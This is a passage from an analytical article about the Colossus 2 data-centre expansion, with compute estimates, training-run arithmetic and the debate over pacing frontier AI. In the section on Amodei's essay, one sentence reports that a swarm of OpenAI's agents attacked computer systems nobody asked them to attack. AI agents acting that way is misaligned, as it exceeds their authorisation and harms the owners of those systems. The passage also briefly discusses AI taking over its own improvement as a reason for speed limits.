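| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 0.82 million (June) | 1.7 million (March 2028) |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft, OpenAI | 0.74 million (June) | |
| Goodnight | Google | 0.25 million (August) | 2.0 million (October 2027) |
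| Hyperion | Meta | None | 3.7 million (January 2028) |

On November 6, Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle above Colossus 2 by electricity, but New Carlisle almost certainly had less computing power. Amazon fills that site with chips of its own design, which do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt than the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's forecasts work out to about 880 H100-equivalents per megawatt for the finished New Carlisle site, while Colossus 2 had almost 1,200 per megawatt in the summer.

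Newer chips will eventually end Colossus 2's lead in the same way. Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents with about 1.6 gigawatts of IT power, nearly twice as much computing per watt as Colossus 2 has now. A site that the developer QTS is building in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, should reach 3.5 million two months earlier.

The record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Starting from the 100,000 H100s there, that trend gives about 1.4 million for late November 2026, so Colossus 2 is currently about on trend. The trend doesn't reach 3.1 million until around July 2027. The site will be half a year ahead of the trend if Musk finishes in January, and about four months ahead if he finishes in March.

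Epoch AI could have missed a rival site. *Largest AI Data Center*, a repost of its analysis, estimates that the data covered only 26% of the world's AI computing power in March 2026. But the researchers looked for the biggest sites first, so most of the missing 74% is probably at smaller ones.

### A company's total computing power

A company can have the largest site without having the most computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of five leading developers used at the end of 2025, regardless of where the chips were or who owned them.

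| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Likely range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Most of these companies spread their work across many sites. OpenAI's site in Abilene had about 250,000 H100-equivalents at the time, a seventh of what the company used. Epoch AI's June data include 17 Google sites, none with more than about 310,000 in the spring. SpaceXAI had around nine-tenths of its computing power in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, so a ranking of single sites makes it look stronger than it was.

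The size of a site matters most for a single very large training run, because chips exchange corrections more slowly over long distances. Even such a run can be split between sites, as Google did when it trained its first Gemini models across several data centers. For other work, such as serving users and testing new ideas, a company can use chips almost anywhere, so its total number of chips matters more than the number at any one site.

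These totals have grown a lot in 2026. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, and committed to spending about $50 billion on it in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending. If computing power grows in line with spending, OpenAI will end the year with around 5 million H100-equivalents. Morales (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that SpaceX would own 1.44 million GPUs with the expansion. That is about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, or two-thirds of OpenAI's likely total, before subtracting the chips it rents to other companies.

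### What one building could train

Researchers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Epoch AI gives a speed of 2.2 × 10²¹ simple 8-bit operations a second for the 440,000 chips at Colossus 2 in June. A building with 220,000 GB300s, half as many chips, can do 1.1 × 10²¹ a second.

No chip keeps up its top speed for a whole run. Assume that the chips achieve 35% of their maximum on average, and that the run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

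1.1 × 10²¹ × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁷ operations

| Training run | Operations |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023 | About 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ |
| One block of 110,000 GB300s for 90 days | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
| One building of 220,000 GB300s for 90 days | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| All 1.21 million chips for 90 days | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |

The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are Epoch AI's estimates. At the same 35%, the building could repeat GPT-4's training in about 14 hours and Grok 4's in about 15 days.

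The building's advantage over current rivals should be less than sixfold, because the leading models of late 2026 have probably used more computing than Grok 4 did, though developers rarely disclose the figures. Many parts of training also need 16-bit numbers, which Nvidia's chips process at half the speed. If the whole run used them, the total would fall to 1.5 × 10²⁷. A building of 220,000 chips also contains two networks of 110,000, so the engineers would have to connect the two well enough to keep both busy on one job.

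The last row is an upper limit that SpaceXAI is very unlikely to reach, because it would have to evict its tenants and switch off Grok for three months.

### Why Spam is for inference

SpaceXAI is wiring Macrohardrr, Minihard and Gun Range for training and plans to use Spam for inference. Inference doesn't need 110,000 chips on one network, so Spam can use fewer and cheaper connections between racks. SpaceXAI can also start using Spam a few racks at a time, which matters because Musk wants the building running by the end of December.

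The division isn't strict. Much of modern training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Making the attempts is inference. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count these attempts as part of an AI company's internal inference, along with evaluations and coding agents. So Spam could produce the attempts while another building uses them to improve the model. SpaceXAI could also serve customers from a training building between runs.

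### How much is left for Grok

Before the expansion, SpaceXAI and its smaller customers had about 345,000 of the 780,000 chips at the two sites, or roughly 0.9 million H100-equivalents. If Anthropic takes 220,000 of the added chips under its October terms, they would have about 785,000, or 2.0 million H100-equivalents. That would more than double the computing power available for Grok and slightly exceed what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. On this measure, the expansion would leave SpaceXAI about a year behind OpenAI.

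Only part of this computing power would go into training the next Grok. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for inference and half for research and training. In 2024, most of its research and training computing power went to experiments rather than final training runs. If SpaceXAI divides its chips the same way, its final training runs will get less than a quarter of the 2.0 million H100-equivalents, or under 0.5 million. One building of 220,000 chips has slightly more than that, about 0.56 million. The figure of 3 × 10²⁷ operations is therefore a reasonable guess, though perhaps a little high, for the largest run SpaceXAI would attempt in early 2027.

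SpaceXAI may need less inference than OpenAI, because Grok earns much less. The Decoder reports that a single tenant, probably Anthropic, paid $1.52 billion of the AI segment's $2.56 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The remaining billion also includes revenue from the social network X. With fewer paying users to serve, SpaceXAI can use a larger share of its chips for research or rent out more of them.

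### How far more computing power improves a model

More computing power reliably makes a language model better at predicting text, but each doubling helps less than the one before. The standard evidence is *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. The prediction error fell smoothly toward a minimum that more computing can't reduce. By their formula, doubling the computing power cuts the error above that minimum by about 10%. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) corrected mistakes in how the formula was fitted and got about 12%. At these rates, a run with six times Grok 4's computing power would cut the error above the minimum by roughly a quarter.

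A quarter could matter more than it seems to. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of such tasks, and one that gets 99.5% right will finish 61%. But a model can also get better at predicting text in ways that no customer notices. The formula doesn't predict which abilities will improve.

The supply of text limits how far this kind of training can grow. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best use of computing power is to enlarge the model and its training text together, with about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter. At that ratio, a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations would produce a model with 5 trillion parameters from 100 trillion tokens. A 90-day run on all of Colossus 2 would need about 230 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues (2024), at Epoch AI, estimated the usable stock of public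 text written by people at around 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for its quality and for how often training can usefully repeat it. A company that needs more must have models write new text or rely on reinforcement learning, and Hoffmann's formula is a poor guide to how well either works.

AI companies' records suggest that computing power is necessary for a leading model but doesn't guarantee one. Colossus 1 was the world's largest AI data center from September 2024 to June 2025, and Grok 4 topped some independent tests for a few weeks in the summer of 2025. That was impressive for a company founded two years earlier, and it would have been impossible without the chips. But rivals soon passed it. Anthropic had only about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, yet by July 2026 even Musk considered it the leader. He had said in September 2025 that winning was never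 among the possible outcomes for Anthropic, but in July he wrote, "I was clearly wrong about Anthropic," according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026).

Larsen and Dean list the inputs to AI progress as computing power for training, computing power for experiments, and labor, which can be human or automated. Colossus 2 adds to the first two. SpaceXAI may be at a disadvantage in labor, because the leading companies increasingly use their own models to develop the next ones, and better models help more.

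### Musk's forecast for Grok

In late September Musk said his company should be able to match Anthropic's models and OpenAI's GPT-6 within two to three months, 凤凰网 reported. He said it would be in the lead in about six months if its "second derivative" stayed strong, meaning its progress kept speeding up. He pointed out that xAI was three years old, while Anthropic was six and OpenAI ten.

The first deadline falls between late November and late December 2026. Grok hadn't met it by early December, as far as independent tests show. In mid-November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the top three on its overall index, so Grok was fourth at best. A new model could still change that before the end of the year.

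The added chips can't do much to help meet this deadline. Even if every rack in Minihard had started on October 1, a 90-day training run there would have ended on December 30, and the company would then have needed time for safety tests and reinforcement learning. A Grok that catches up in December would have to be trained on the chips that were running in September.

The six-month forecast, for late March 2027, is more realistic in terms of computing. A run that began in Minihard in early December would finish in early March. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google will have done another six months of work by then, some of it at Colossus 2 in Anthropic's case. To lead in March, SpaceXAI would have to improve faster than companies that have more computing power and better models, which is possible but unlikely.

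### Musk's support for slowing AI development

On September 12, 2026, twelve days before Musk announced the expansion, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the call the same day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026).

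In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and for outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two things had changed his mind: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it increasingly helps to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

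His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

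None of the three, as Amodei lists them, limits how many chips a company may buy, and neither does Musk's own proposal from July. He suggested that rival laboratories review one another's most advanced models before release, with the government as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). Such a review could delay a model's release but wouldn't delay the construction of a data center.

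So Musk can support Amodei's essay and double Colossus 2 without contradicting himself. The chips could serve customers or run safety research while the models improve at whatever rate the companies agree on. Catching up with Anthropic wouldn't directly speed up progress in the most advanced models, because SpaceXAI would only be repeating what other companies had already done, though it might push those companies to hurry. But Musk's support for the essay does conflict with his six-month forecast, because a company that plans to go from behind its rivals to ahead of them by March is trying to advance the frontier as fast as it can.

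Amodei has a milder version of the same problem, because Anthropic is renting more of the Colossus sites while arguing for slower progress. Anthropic would have to show that the extra chips go mainly to customers and safety work.

Larsen and Dean, who favor pacing, propose a way to check this. Every AI company would log what its chips do, sort the work by whether it makes models more capable, and publish each category's share after an independent audit. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to improve its models and 19% to serve customers. It then moves most of that 64% to serving customers and safety work, and keeps its data centers. New racks that haven't started work count as idle. Under this plan, Spam would be fairly harmless if it only answered Grok users' questions, but any attempts it generated for reinforcement learning would count against the company.

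They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster, by about a year. But a cap on the share allows more computing power to be used as the total grows. At 15%, SpaceXAI could have used about 130,000 H100-equivalents to improve its models before the Colossus 2 expansion, and could use about 300,000 after it, which is more than all of Colossus 1. A lasting slowdown would therefore also require limiting the total number of chips, or lowering the cap as that number grows.

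Amodei's second essay, from November, is more specific than the one Musk backed. Its proposed principles for legislation include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A binding speed limit would make extra chips less valuable for research but leave their rental value mostly intact, so SpaceX could probably accept it more easily than a company that only develops models.

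Some critics want regulation but don't trust the companies to design it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Musk's company, by contrast, is behind and has just bought hundreds of thousands of chips, so a slowdown would hurt it. His support for one may be sincere, or he may not expect any rule to bind him soon. What he has done since then fits the second explanation better.

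Opponents of slowing AI development would welcome the expansion. The Trump administration's main objection to a slowdown is that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On that view, every chip SpaceX turns on in Memphis helps keep the country ahead, whether it runs Grok or Claude.

The size of Colossus 2 weakens this argument somewhat. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) put Huawei's site in Horinger, in northern China, at 81,000 H100-equivalents in November, about a twentieth of Colossus 2. The largest Chinese site in the June data, owned by Alibaba, had 130,000. China could have large sites that Epoch AI hasn't found, and Chinese companies can combine many small ones or rent chips abroad. But if these figures are roughly right, American companies could slow down for some months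 and their largest data centers would still have far more computing power than China's.
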